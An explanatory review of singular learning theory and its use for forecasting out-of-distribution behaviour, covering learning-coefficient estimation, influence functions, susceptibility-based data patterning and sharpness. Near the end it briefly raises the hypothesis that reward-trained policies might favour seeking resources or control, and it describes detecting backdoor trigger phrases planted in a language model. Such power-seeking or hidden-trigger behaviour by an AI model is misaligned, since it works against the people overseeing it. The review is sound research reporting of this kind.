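Mathematicians know exact learning coefficients for only a few kinds of model, including deep linear networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives a method that always finishes for polynomials in two variables. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds for nonlinear three-layer networks. Researchers have to estimate the coefficient of a transformer.

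Lau and colleagues' estimator measures how much the loss rises when the weights move around near the trained solution:

estimated λ = nβ [average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*)], with β = 1/log n

The samples come from a local posterior proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). β flattens the posterior, which spreads out the samples, and γ controls how strongly they are pulled towards the trained weights w*. For 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086. If the sampled weights have an average loss 0.0092 higher than the trained model's, the estimate is 1,086 × 0.0092, or about 10.

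The one-weight examples show why this works. If the loss is w² and the pull is negligible, the average loss of the samples is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is ¼.

Researchers draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise to each step. They have to choose the step size, the number of steps and the strength of the pull, and each can be set too high or too low.

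| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | The samples don't spread far enough, so the estimate is too low | Numerical errors raise the estimate or make the sampler diverge |
| Number of steps | Sampling ends before the loss has levelled off, so the estimate is too low | The extra steps waste compute, and the sampler has more time to wander off |
| Pull towards the trained weights | The sampler may reach a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative | The pull overwhelms the loss, so the samples no longer reflect its shape |

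Lau and colleagues recommend checking that the loss has stopped rising and discarding the samples from before that point. In their main tests they discarded the first 90% of samples. They also calculate how often a more exact sampler would have accepted the steps, and aim for 90–95%.

The size of the neighbourhood also matters in principle. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that a neighbourhood's coefficient is the lowest coefficient of any solution inside it, so enlarging the neighbourhood can lower the coefficient but never raise it. If the neighbourhood is too wide, the estimate may therefore describe a different solution from the one the researcher meant to measure.

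Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and the estimates closely matched the exact coefficients. They stayed accurate when sampling started from weights found by ordinary training. This accuracy surprised Murfet, who had expected sampling to fail at that scale. But the researchers had to tune the settings separately for each range of model sizes, and some samplers still diverged. Nobody has proved that the sampler converges, or that the pull leaves the coefficient unchanged.

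Deep linear networks are also less singular than ordinary networks. Murfet said researchers have "basically no idea" whether the estimates are accurate for language models. He trusts changes in the estimate during training more than its absolute value. Errors in the absolute value matter for a forecast, because the formula multiplies the difference between two coefficients by log n. With 10,000 examples, an error of 2 in that difference shifts the log odds by 18 nats.

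### From a preferred solution to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to use the theory to predict whether the next bracket model will accept `())(`. The argument needs four premises:

1. The posterior puts most of its probability on the solution with the lowest nLₙ + λ log n.
2. Gradient descent usually ends at a solution that the posterior favours.
3. The forecaster knows the candidate solutions and can measure their losses and coefficients.
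4. The forecaster knows what each solution does with `())(`.

Watanabe proved the formula behind the first premise under several assumptions. The loss must be analytic, a strong form of smoothness that ReLU networks don't have. The best weights must all give the same output probabilities on the training source. This requirement is part of a broader condition, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable that condition is for real data. The dataset must also be large enough that the omitted terms don't matter.

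It is unclear how much data the formula needs for networks with millions of weights. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the formula becomes exact with enough data, but objects that its errors at realistic dataset sizes could be huge, perhaps exponential in the number of weights. It also objects that the theory requires singularities to be exact. For example, if the loss is w⁴ + 0.001w², the exact coefficient is ½, because the w² term dominates very close to the minimum. But this only matters at tolerances below about one in a million, so with 10,000 examples the posterior would behave as if the coefficient were about ¼. The sampling estimate would also be close to ¼, making it a better guide here than the exact value.

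In response to worries about large n, Murfet says that experiments have to settle when the formula applies. So far the formula has worked better at small n than he expected, but he considers it an open question whether it applies to large language models.

### Whether gradient descent behaves like Bayesian sampling

Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the second premise is a hypothesis. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which the premise would hold. The steps must be small, each batch must be a tiny fraction of the dataset, and the random variation between batches must change slowly with the weights and be equally strong in every direction. Under these conditions, gradient descent samples from a version of the posterior whose spread increases with the learning rate.

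The last condition fails in the thermometer model. The choice of batch affects how far a and b move together, but never moves them along the line a + b = 1. Training from a given start therefore always ends at the same point, however noisy the batches are, whereas the posterior spreads along the whole line.

Training can also get stuck in a poor local minimum. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares a Bayesian theory of a small attention model with ordinary training. In the theory, random noise eventually frees the model from any such minimum, but ordinary training may stay there. The two agreed in the experiments because the training procedure filtered out runs that got stuck, which a forecaster can't do for a run that hasn't happened yet.

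*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points out that the theory describes the average loss over the source as the dataset grows, whereas gradient descent minimises the loss on one fixed sample, and that loss may have a different shape. Experiments have confirmed the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the theory's link to staged learning under gradient descent a conjecture.

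Researchers can partly avoid the problem by applying the theory only locally. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for instance, treats the weights around each saved point of an ordinary training run as a small Bayesian model. This lets them study the solution training reached, but it doesn't show why training reached that one instead of another.

Murfet thinks the theory is more likely to predict training when the competing solutions are close together. Suppose a partly trained network could take either a simpler next step or a more accurate one. The formula predicts which step the posterior favours, and researchers can test whether training takes it. If the solutions are far apart, the outcome depends on the whole route training takes through weight space. The BERT copies that generalised well lay in different basins from those that generalised badly,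 so they look like the harder case.

### Knowing the candidates and what they do

The third premise holds at least roughly for the bracket task, because researchers already know about Nested and Equal-Count. But estimating a solution's coefficient requires weights that implement it, so the forecaster must first train at least one copy that follows each rule. By then it may be simpler to train more copies and count how many follow each rule. The estimates would be more useful for predicting how a change in the data will shift the balance between the rules. Wang and Murfet use them this way, through susceptibilities.

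For a language model, the forecaster would also have to account for solutions nobody has thought of, because the posterior probability of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the regions of weights that produce it. A thousand separate regions of equal probability have a combined advantage of about 7 nats over a single one, and a comparison between two trained models would miss this.

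The fourth premise requires evidence from outside the theory. Both terms in the formula depend only on the loss over the training source, and the missing bracket strings don't contribute to that loss. In the thermometer model, every point on the line a + b = 1 has the same loss and the same coefficient, ½, so the formula doesn't distinguish between the models that output 20, 0 and 10 degrees when the second thermometer breaks. Even when the coefficients differ, the forecaster can't tell from the lower one whether the model will accept `())(`. The forecaster has to run the model on such strings or work out its algorithm from its weights.

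### The dispute over generalisation

The best-known criticism of the theory's relevance to neural networks concerns ordinary test error. With n training examples, the Bayesian prediction's expected loss on new inputs from the same source is about λ/n above the minimum, where λ is the learning coefficient. If λ is 10 and n is 10,000, the difference is 0.001. This result suggests that a network with millions of weights can generalise well if its learning coefficient is low.

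In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argued that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. Which functions a Bayesian learner favours depends on its prior and on its parameter–function map, which determines the function that each setting of the weights produces. The theory's main results hold for almost any prior and a very wide range of maps, so they can't explain why neural networks favour functions that suit real problems when other singular models might favour useless ones.

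To illustrate this, Skalse described a model with 15 weights that outputs polynomials up to x⁴. The coefficient of x² is a product of three weights, for example, and that of x⁴ is a product of five. If the only training example maps an input of 1 to an output of 1, many polynomials fit. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because more of the weights can vary without changing the function, and that training would therefore favour this needlessly complicated answer.

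Murfet replied that he wasn't sure the learning coefficients came out this way. In fact, they are equal if the training inputs cover a range of x. The data then determine all five polynomial coefficients, and each adds ½ to the learning coefficient λ, no matter how many weights are multiplied to produce it, so λ is 5/2 for both x² and x⁴. But Murfet agreed that other models would illustrate Skalse's point.

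Lau and colleagues later built one in response to Skalse. It has a single weight w between 0 and 1, and outputs

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a simple function that returns its input, and f₂ is a table of random answers. The learning coefficient is ½ for the simple function, at w = 1, but only 1/16 for the random table, at w = 0. The table's coefficient is lower because w⁸ is tiny when w is small, so moving w slightly away from 0 hardly changes the output. A low coefficient therefore means that a function is easy for a particular model to represent precisely, but the function may not be simple in any other sense.

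Jesse Hoogland, another researcher who works on the theory, considered Skalse's polynomial example unrepresentative because its weights have the same symmetries everywhere. In a neural network, simpler functions tend to leave more ways to change the weights without changing the function. For example, the graph of a ReLU network with one input is a line with kinks in it. If the segments on either side of a kink have the same slope, the kink disappears, and the weights that set its position can vary without changing the function. Another commenter made a similar argument about the spare hidden unit, which is spare only when the function is simple enough not to need it.

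Skalse agreed that low coefficients probably go with simple functions in neural networks. He objected that this is an extra assumption about networks, and that singular learning theory adds little once we grant it. In his view, far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones, and training is roughly like picking at random from the settings that fit the data. He also said that results for unlimited data are less interesting, because classical learning theory already shows that well-behaved learners generalise given enough examples.

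Murfet separated the question of how a model with more weights than examples can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do so on real data. He thinks the theory comes close to answering the first, but conceded that it doesn't answer the second and that some introductions to it had given readers the wrong impression. He still thought it useful to reduce the second question to why networks have low learning coefficients and low singular fluctuation, a related quantity, on natural data. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* suggested that Skalse's post could have started by setting out the gap between what people want to know and what the theory currently shows.

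Muta and Imaizumi have since made the connection to ordinary training less dependent on Bayesian assumptions. They ask how many of the models near a best solution are needed to approximate the rest to a given accuracy. For accuracies that aren't too fine, this number has an upper limit that depends on the coefficient and not explicitly on the number of weights. Such limits help bound the gap between training and test error for any method that ends in that neighbourhood, but only for test inputs from the same source as the training data.

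Skalse thinks gradient descent is close enough to Bayesian sampling that he doesn't count the difference against singular learning theory, while Murfet thinks the difference is probably larger. One commenter on Skalse's post pointed out that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise their training examples even though a general solution exists. Another replied that the Bayesian posterior also gives memorisation some probability, so it should happen occasionally. Deciding between these arguments would require comparing how often training leads to memorisation with the probability the posterior gives it.

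To forecast OOD behaviour, Skalse recommends studying the parameter–function map directly to find out which kinds of function each architecture favours. A function has an output for every input, including those missing from training, so this approach could in principle predict behaviour that the training loss does not determine. Hoogland expects the geometry of the loss to be a better starting point, because it might reveal general patterns that don't depend on architectural details.

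## Testing the theory in small transformers

The free energy formula compares whole solutions, but a forecaster usually wants to know what a change in the training data would do. Researchers have linked the two by sampling weights from the local posterior and recording which quantities rise and fall together. Most of these studies come from the research organisation Timaeus, where Murfet and Hoogland work, and its collaborators.

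### Influence as a covariance

Suppose training example i gets a small extra weight ε in the loss. The new posterior probability of each parameter setting w is the old one times exp(−εℓᵢ(w)), rescaled so that the total is 1, where ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on example i. Settings with high loss on the example lose probability, so if they also tend to give high values of some behaviour f, the posterior average of f falls.

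For small ε, the multiplier is about 1 − εℓᵢ(w). Writing E for an average over the old posterior, the new average of f is

(E[f] − εE[fℓᵢ]) / (1 − εE[ℓᵢ]) ≈ E[f] − ε(E[fℓᵢ] − E[f]E[ℓᵢ])

The last bracket is the covariance of f and ℓᵢ, which is positive if they tend to be high together. The average of f therefore changes at the rate −Cov(f, ℓᵢ). *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rate as an influence score and estimates it by sampling from the local posterior around a trained model.

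As a small worked case, we take four sampled settings of the thermometer model on the line a + b = 1 and add the earlier example, in which the first thermometer correctly reads 1 and the broken second one reads 0. We write f for the model's output in a 20-degree room when the second thermometer shows 0.

| Sampled a | Output f | Loss on the new example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 0.36 |
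| 0.6 | 12 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 0.09 |

The covariance of the last two columns is −0.5, so the influence is 0.5. An extra weight of 0.1 should therefore raise the average output from 10 to 10.05. Reweighting the four settings exactly also gives 10.05.

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) use the same covariance, taken between the losses on two inputs, to measure whether a model handles both with the same weights. If two tasks depend on separate weights, random changes to the weights affect their losses independently, and the covariance should be zero. They trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for each task. Covariances between the tasks clustered tightly around zero, while those within a task were much larger.

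### What sampling gains over inverting a Hessian

If the loss is roughly quadratic near the trained weights, the leading term of the Bayesian influence is

−∇fᵀ (H + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here H is the Hessian of the summed training loss, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the strength of the pull towards the trained weights. This is the classical influence formula with γ as the damping. Sampling therefore doesn't solve the problem of flat directions, where the size of the predicted change still depends on the researcher's choice of γ.

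The sampler never forms or inverts a matrix, so it doesn't need EK-FAC's assumptions about layers, activations and error signals. It also works for attention and normalisation layers, which EK-FAC leaves out. The covariance includes effects that a single gradient doesn't capture. For example, if f and ℓᵢ both have zero slope at the trained weights, the classical formula gives an influence of zero, even though the two may rise together as the weights move away. Researchers can also calculate the covariance at any point in training, whereas the classical derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum.

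However, the accuracy of sampling depends on the sampler, whose settings researchers mostly find by trial and error. Each draw also requires running the model on every training example and query of interest. EK-FAC spends most of its time estimating the curvature and can reuse that estimate, so it suits large numbers of queries. Kreer and colleagues compared the two methods on Pythia, a family of open language models, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries. Sampling was about 100 times faster for the largest models, which had up to 2.8 billion weights, but EK-FAC was about five times faster for a small image classifier.

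### Bayesian influence functions in retraining tests

That image classifier was a ResNet-9 with two million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. Kreer and colleagues retrained it on 100 random subsets and repeated the experiment five times with different seeds. Bayesian influence functions predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better with small amounts of data and slightly worse with large amounts. Both beat gradient similarity and TRAK, although the researchers ran TRAK on a single model instead of averaging over several.

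The scores varied widely across the five repetitions, and the methods tended to do well or badly together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the linear datamodeling score is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of individual examples. Another possible reason is that they retrained only once per subset, so the scores include the noise between training runs, which Vary and colleagues found to be large for CIFAR-10. The formula Kreer and colleagues give, as written, also ranks the test images within each retrained model, whereas the usual score ranks the subsets for each image. A method could then do well partly by predicting which images are always difficult.

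The Bayesian method did worse in the language-model test. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights, on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia text. EK-FAC scored 0.221, gradient similarity 0.198 and the Bayesian method 0.110, even after a wide search for good sampler settings. They blame immature sampling practice and expect to close the gap. Until they do, a forecaster with a small language model would do better with gradient similarity than with the Bayesian method.

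They didn't retrain the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The evidence for that model is that the scores link related words, such as "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". These links are plausible, but they don't show whether deleting the linked text would change the model as predicted.

### Influence that changes during training

Most attribution methods give each example one score for all of training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses singular learning theory to argue that an example's influence should change as the model moves between solutions.

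Suppose the posterior is split between solutions U and V, with probabilities p and 1 − p. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j then has two parts. One is the average covariance within each solution. The other comes from the difference between the solutions:

p(1 − p) × (difference in average loss on i) × (difference in average loss on j)

If V's loss is lower than U's by 2 on i and by 1 on j, this part is 0.5 when the posterior is evenly split between them, but only 0.02 when one solution has 99% of the probability. Influence can therefore peak midway through a transition, especially for the examples on which the solutions differ most. If V is better on i but worse on j, the sign reverses, and giving i more weight makes the model worse on j.

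Lee and colleagues tested this on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight living things. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on the dog helped the network learn about the sparrow while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered that learning once it was separating mammals from birds. The influence peaked as the network began to make each new distinction.

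Retraining without one example gave similar curves. This agreement is partly due to the researchers displaying the sampler settings that best matched the retraining results, but a direct calculation for the linear network gave the same pattern. They also removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different times. Removing it harmed learning about the cat most around pass 3,000 and helped most around pass 6,000, close to the lowest and highest points of the influence curve.

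Learning opening brackets at first helped Pythia-14M learn closing brackets, and vice versa, but the effect soon reversed. The researchers also studied induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared before. A model that has read "the cat" can use induction to predict "cat" the next time it sees "the". They trained a new copy of Pythia-14M, saving it every 100 steps, and measured influence between repeated stretches of random tokens. The influence jumped as induction developed, but a standard measure of the attention heads responsible began to rise slightly earlier. The jump therefore confirmed the change but gave no advance warning of it.

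In a further experiment, giving repeated patterns extra weight sped up the formation of induction heads much more when the heads were beginning to form than it did earlier. An influence score computed from the finished model doesn't show this effect of timing. Unrolled differentiation covers all of training, but Lee and colleagues point out that positive and negative contributions from different stages can cancel. The total may still correctly predict an example's final effect while hiding its role in a particular stage.

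### From influence to susceptibility

A susceptibility is also a covariance under the local posterior, but it concerns the geometry of the solution. In place of a behaviour f, it uses the rise in training loss above the trained model's loss:

φ(w) = L(w) − L(w*)

Researchers study one part of the network, such as an attention head, by letting only that part's weights vary. When all the weights vary, nβ times the average of φ is the estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) from the previous section.

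The change to the data is a slight tilt. Training draws from the original source with probability 1 − h and uses example x with probability h, so the loss becomes L + h(ℓₓ − L). The same derivation as before gives the susceptibility:

χₓ = −Cov(φ, ℓₓ − L)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the rate at which the average of φ changes as h increases from zero. Wang and Murfet interpret a positive value as a sign that more of example x would raise the solution's LLC, which would make the posterior favour that solution less.

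They use the relationship in reverse. A researcher first chooses the change in geometry and then solves for the smallest change in the data that should produce it. They call this patterning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three bracket strings have these susceptibilities:

| | String A | String B | String C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a model that follows Nested | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| At a model that follows Equal-Count | 1 | 3 | 2 |
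| Gap (Equal-Count minus Nested) | −2 | 2 | 0 |

To favour Nested, the researcher changes each string's weight in proportion to its gap, lowering A's weight by 2 units and raising B's by 2. The predicted change is −2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = −4 for Nested and −2 × 1 + 2 × 3 = +4 for Equal-Count. Using the gaps gives the smallest weight change that produces these effects when the squared entries in each row add up to the same total, as they do here. Otherwise, the gaps need a correction.

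### Steering models towards one bracket rule

Wang and Murfet tested patterning on the bracket task, where Nested and Equal-Count both fit all the training data. They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' two- and three-layer models. They averaged these over the three models with the highest OOD accuracy (about 91%) to represent Nested, and over the three with the lowest (11%, 0.1% and 0%) to represent Equal-Count.

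The strings with the largest gaps fell into recognisable types. Those expected to raise Nested's LLC included "almost nested" strings such as `()))` (running height 1, 0, −1, −2), which would be correct without the two extra closing brackets at the end. Those expected to raise Equal-Count's LLC included "almost equal" strings such as `))()` (running height −1, −2, −1, −2), which have two brackets too many of one kind and whose running height is below zero more often than above it. Both rules label all these strings False, so adding them doesn't show the model which rule to follow.

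Some correctly nested strings had slightly more extreme gaps in the second direction, but the researchers couldn't see what these strings had in common and set them aside. They then wrote programs to generate more strings of the two types they had recognised, so the retraining tested a human summary of the susceptibilities rather than the exact weights from the patterning equation.

For the Almost Nested dataset, Wang and Murfet replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 False strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested ones. For the Almost Equal dataset, they report removing 67,100 False strings and adding four copies each of 19,000 almost equal ones. These numbers don't balance, because four copies of 19,000 strings make 76,000.

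They trained 100 new models on each version, one for every combination of ten seeds and ten data orders. As before, higher OOD accuracy means more answers agree with Nested.

| Training data | Intended effect on LLCs | Measured effect on LLCs | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | Raise Nested's | Nested's rose, Equal-Count's barely changed | 0.004 |
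| Almost Equal | Raise Equal-Count's | Both fell, Nested's by much more | 0.497 |

With Almost Nested, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. With Almost Equal, more models learned Nested than before, but many still didn't. Wang and Murfet attribute the weaker effect of Almost Equal to its strings being more common. About 3,700 of 100,000 random strings are almost equal, compared with only about 500 that are almost nested, so the original data contained hardly any of the strings that Almost Nested added.

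### When the outcome is right but the mechanism is wrong

The forecast depends on two steps. Susceptibilities have to predict how the new data will change each rule's LLC, and the LLCs have to predict which rule new models will learn. Both steps worked for Almost Nested. For Almost Equal, the first step failed, because Equal-Count's LLC fell although susceptibilities predicted it would rise. The second step still worked, since Nested's LLC fell more than Equal-Count's and more models learned Nested.

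The experiment thus supports the link between LLCs and learned rules more strongly than it supports using susceptibilities to design data, but the support for both is modest. Two predictions of direction would both be right by chance one time in four, although Nested disappeared completely in the first case, which is a much larger effect than seed noise could plausibly produce.

Wang and Murfet suggest that the step may have failed because the change was too large. Susceptibilities describe infinitesimal tilts, but almost equal strings ended up making up about 70% of the False examples.

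The definition of susceptibility may also explain part of the disagreement. Suppose the loss is w² on ordinary examples and 2w² on example x. Adding more of x narrows the posterior, so the average of the old loss falls and the susceptibility is negative. But the LLC on the new data is still ½, because the new loss is steeper by exactly enough to cancel the narrowing. A susceptibility measures how the average of the old loss changes as the posterior changes, whereas Wang and Murfet's check recalculated the LLC with the new loss, so the two can disagree even for tiny changes in the data.

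A simpler method might have made the same forecasts. In an almost nested string, the height falls below zero only at the very end, so the string does little to help a model learn to look for such dips. An almost equal string usually has many dips. Someone who knew both rules could have predicted from this that the first type would discourage Nested and the second would encourage it. That argument comes after the results, so it deserves less credit than a recorded forecast. But Wang and Murfet report no comparison with strings a person chose this way, or with random changes of the same size.

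The theory also didn't predict what share of models would follow each rule. For two solutions with equal loss, the free energy formula gives odds of n raised to the power of the difference in LLC. With 200,000 training strings, a difference of 1 would make one rule 200,000 times as probable as the other. If the original mean accuracy of 0.310 is roughly the share of models following Nested, the formula implies a difference of only about 0.07. Either the two LLCs were nearly equal, or the terms the formula omits mattered, or training doesn't produce solutions in proportion to their posterior probability.

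### Growing and suppressing an induction circuit

The companion experiment used a language model with three million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. In such a model, a head in the first layer records which token came before each position, and a head in the next layer uses this to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The two heads form the induction circuit.

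Wang and Murfet calculated a susceptibility for each head on each training token, which gave 16 numbers per token. They looked for the main patterns of variation in these numbers. The first accounted for about 96% of the variation. The second accounted for only about 2%, but it separated tokens that continue a repeated sequence from most others, and earlier work had linked it to the induction circuit. The patterning equation therefore predicted that changing the weight of those tokens in the training loss would strengthen or weaken the circuit.

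They trained four models at each of four weights.

| Weight on the repeated-sequence tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no induction heads formed |
| 1 (unchanged) | Usually one induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | The circuit formed earlier |
| 4 | The circuit formed earlier and was stronger, often with three induction heads |

The forecast was right in both directions, but it wasn't difficult to make. A model that gets no reward for continuing repeated sequences is unlikely to learn how. A developer could find such sequences with a simple text search, and Wang and Murfet didn't compare their method with one. The changes also had side effects on other behaviour. All three altered versions had a higher loss on ordinary text than the unaltered one, and removing the repeated-sequence tokens also affected how the heads responded to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets.

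The researchers measured the models' circuits but did not test how the models respond to new kinds of input. They acknowledge that the link between such internal measurements and later behaviour, including safety, needs further study.

### Reading the rule from a model's attention

Patterning forecasts how a population of models will change. Li and colleagues had asked, on the same task, whether a researcher could examine a single model on familiar strings and predict what it would do with those missing from training.

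Li and colleagues trained 270 models with one to three layers and looked at how the attention heads distributed attention when the model reached the end of a string. Some heads separated positions where the running height was below zero from all the others, which is the distinction Nested depends on. The researchers labelled a head hierarchical if it made this separation on at least 80% of the familiar strings containing both kinds of position.

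Models with at least one hierarchical head were more likely to follow Nested on the missing strings. This was true within both the two-layer and the three-layer models. Knowing whether a model had such heads improved the forecast even when the researchers already knew the model's settings. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned Nested.

The heads that helped to predict a model's rule didn't necessarily cause the model to follow it. When the researchers made a head attend equally to every position, some models followed Nested more closely, so those heads had been making the models follow the rule less closely. The effects of removing a head were only weakly related between familiar strings and the missing ones. Of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings, 23% were not hierarchical on the missing strings. A forecaster can use the heads to predict the rule without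 knowing how the model carries it out, but this might fail for models trained in another way.

A model's behaviour on familiar strings can also give no sign of a rule it uses on missing ones. Some one-layer models trained without weight decay accepted any missing string that began with an opening bracket and rejected any that began with a closing one. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, which they labelled with more than 99% accuracy, because it would mislabel half of the False ones. Li and colleagues think the models learned the rule early in training and later learned to override it only on the kinds of string they were trained on. These models had an OOD accuracy of about 55%, because slightly more than half of the missing strings begin with a closing bracket.

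Weight decay, which people often expect to favour simpler rules, pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards Equal-Count but two-layer models towards Nested. This fits what Lau and colleagues showed with their one-weight model, that simplicity depends on the architecture. A forecaster therefore can't rank the two rules by simplicity without knowing which model will learn them.

### Solutions that give way, and rewards instead of labels

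The solution a model learns can also depend on when training stops. Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this in transformers trained on in-context linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule, and the model has to predict the next output. The model can first learn a general solution that also works for new rules, then shift to one specialised for the rules in the training data.

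The free energy formula predicts such a switch if the general solution has a lower LLC but a slightly higher loss. Lee and colleagues cite this as one of the transitions that motivate their work on changing influence. A forecast of how such a model will handle new rules would have to state how long training will last, because more training could improve the ordinary test score and make the OOD answers worse.

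Elliott and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to models that learn from rewards. They replace loss with regret, which is how much less reward a policy gets than the best possible policy. Wang and Murfet explain that the posterior can give more weight to a simple policy with higher regret than to a complex one with lower regret.

Their example is an agent that gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually but not always in the corner. "Go to the corner" may be simpler to represent than "go to the cheese", so the posterior could favour it even though it sometimes misses the reward. An agent that learned to go to the corner would still go there if the cheese were always somewhere else. Wang and Murfet suggest that the posterior might favour seeking resources or control in the same way, because it is useful in many environments and may be simpler than the best policy for each.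 They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiments didn't involve rewards.

### How large the models have been

Researchers have taken measurements on much larger models than they have retrained.

| Method | Largest model measured | Largest model in a test that changed the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Local learning coefficient | Around a billion weights | Three-layer bracket models |
| Susceptibilities and patterning | 14 million weights, with preliminary results around a billion | 3 million weights |
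| Bayesian influence functions | 2.8 billion weights | 14 million weights |
| Stagewise attribution | 14 million weights | A small language model |
| Attention patterns | Three-layer bracket models | None |

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a relative of the Bayesian influence function. It measures how the loss on a model's answer varies with the model's losses on a set of trusted examples. A weak correlation suggests that the model produced the answer in an unusual way. On Llama 3.1 8B, this separated answers caused by a planted trigger phrase from normal ones almost perfectly. The sampling can therefore give a useful signal in a model with eight billion weights, but the method can't be applied until the new input is available, and it doesn't predict the effect of changing the training data.

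Patterning also takes a lot of computing at present. Measuring the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computing as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models grow, because the computing needed for training grows roughly with the square of model size if developers increase the data to match, while the computing needed to measure a fixed set of susceptibilities grows only in proportion to size. They also suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities, or changing the data only during the short periods when a circuit is forming.

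## What the shape of the loss landscape predicts

The local learning coefficient measures how freely the weights can move around a solution, but estimating it takes careful sampling. Researchers have long used simpler measures of sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights. They call a solution with low sharpness flat. Measuring sharpness takes only the trained model and some of its training data. If sharpness predicted out-of-distribution (OOD) behaviour, a forecaster could choose between two finished models without any OOD inputs.

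### How researchers measure sharpness

The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, describes a typical direction. Adding independent random noise with standard deviation ρ to every weight raises the loss on average by about ½ρ² times the trace.

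The top eigenvalue and the trace can rank solutions differently. Suppose solution A has a curvature of 100 in one direction and zero in all the others, while solution B has a curvature of 0.001 in each of a million directions. A has the larger top eigenvalue (100 against 0.001), but B has the larger trace (1,000 against 100).

Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss that can result from moving the weights by at most a fixed distance ρ. Researchers search for that move by gradient ascent, so they don't need the Hessian. At an exact minimum, and for small ρ, the rise is ½ρ² times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that away from a minimum, the measure mostly reflects the slope of the loss. This matters because developers often stop training before reaching a minimum.

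### Why researchers expected flat minima to generalise

Test examples differ from training examples, so they give a slightly different loss surface. Suppose this moves the minimum by 0.1 along one weight. The trained model's test loss is then ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 above the minimum if the curvature along that weight is 100, but only 0.005 above it if the curvature is 1.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) describes two further arguments. A developer can round the weights of a flat solution without hurting its performance much, so the solution takes fewer bits to describe and is in that sense simpler. And if small changes in the weights don't alter the model's answers on the training examples, the boundary between its answers is probably far from those examples.

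Flat solutions may also be easier to find. If one solution is twice as wide as another in each of N directions, it fills 2ᴺ times the volume, so training should be more likely to end there. Fan and colleagues call this the volume hypothesis. It resembles the argument from singular learning theory that the posterior favours solutions whose parameters can change more without raising the loss.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for flat solutions. At each step it finds nearby weights with a higher loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) reports that SAM raised the test accuracy of a large image classifier from 81.5% to 83.6% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

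### Changing the sharpness without changing the model

A network with two weights that outputs u × v × x can be trained to copy its input x. If x² averages 1 over the inputs, the squared-error loss is (uv − 1)². Every pair of weights with uv = 1 has zero loss and gives the same output on every input. But the largest Hessian eigenvalue at these solutions is 2(u² + v²), which grows without limit as one weight grows and the other shrinks.

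| Weights (u, v) | Output | Largest eigenvalue | Worst rise in loss within a distance of 0.1 | Worst rise if each weight changes by up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | 4 | About 0.02 | 0.044 |
| (10, 0.1) | x | About 200 | About 1 | 0.044 |
| (100, 0.01) | x | About 20,000 | About 100 | 0.044 |

Larger networks have the same freedom, which Dinh and colleagues used in 2017 to argue that the measures of sharpness then in use couldn't explain generalisation.

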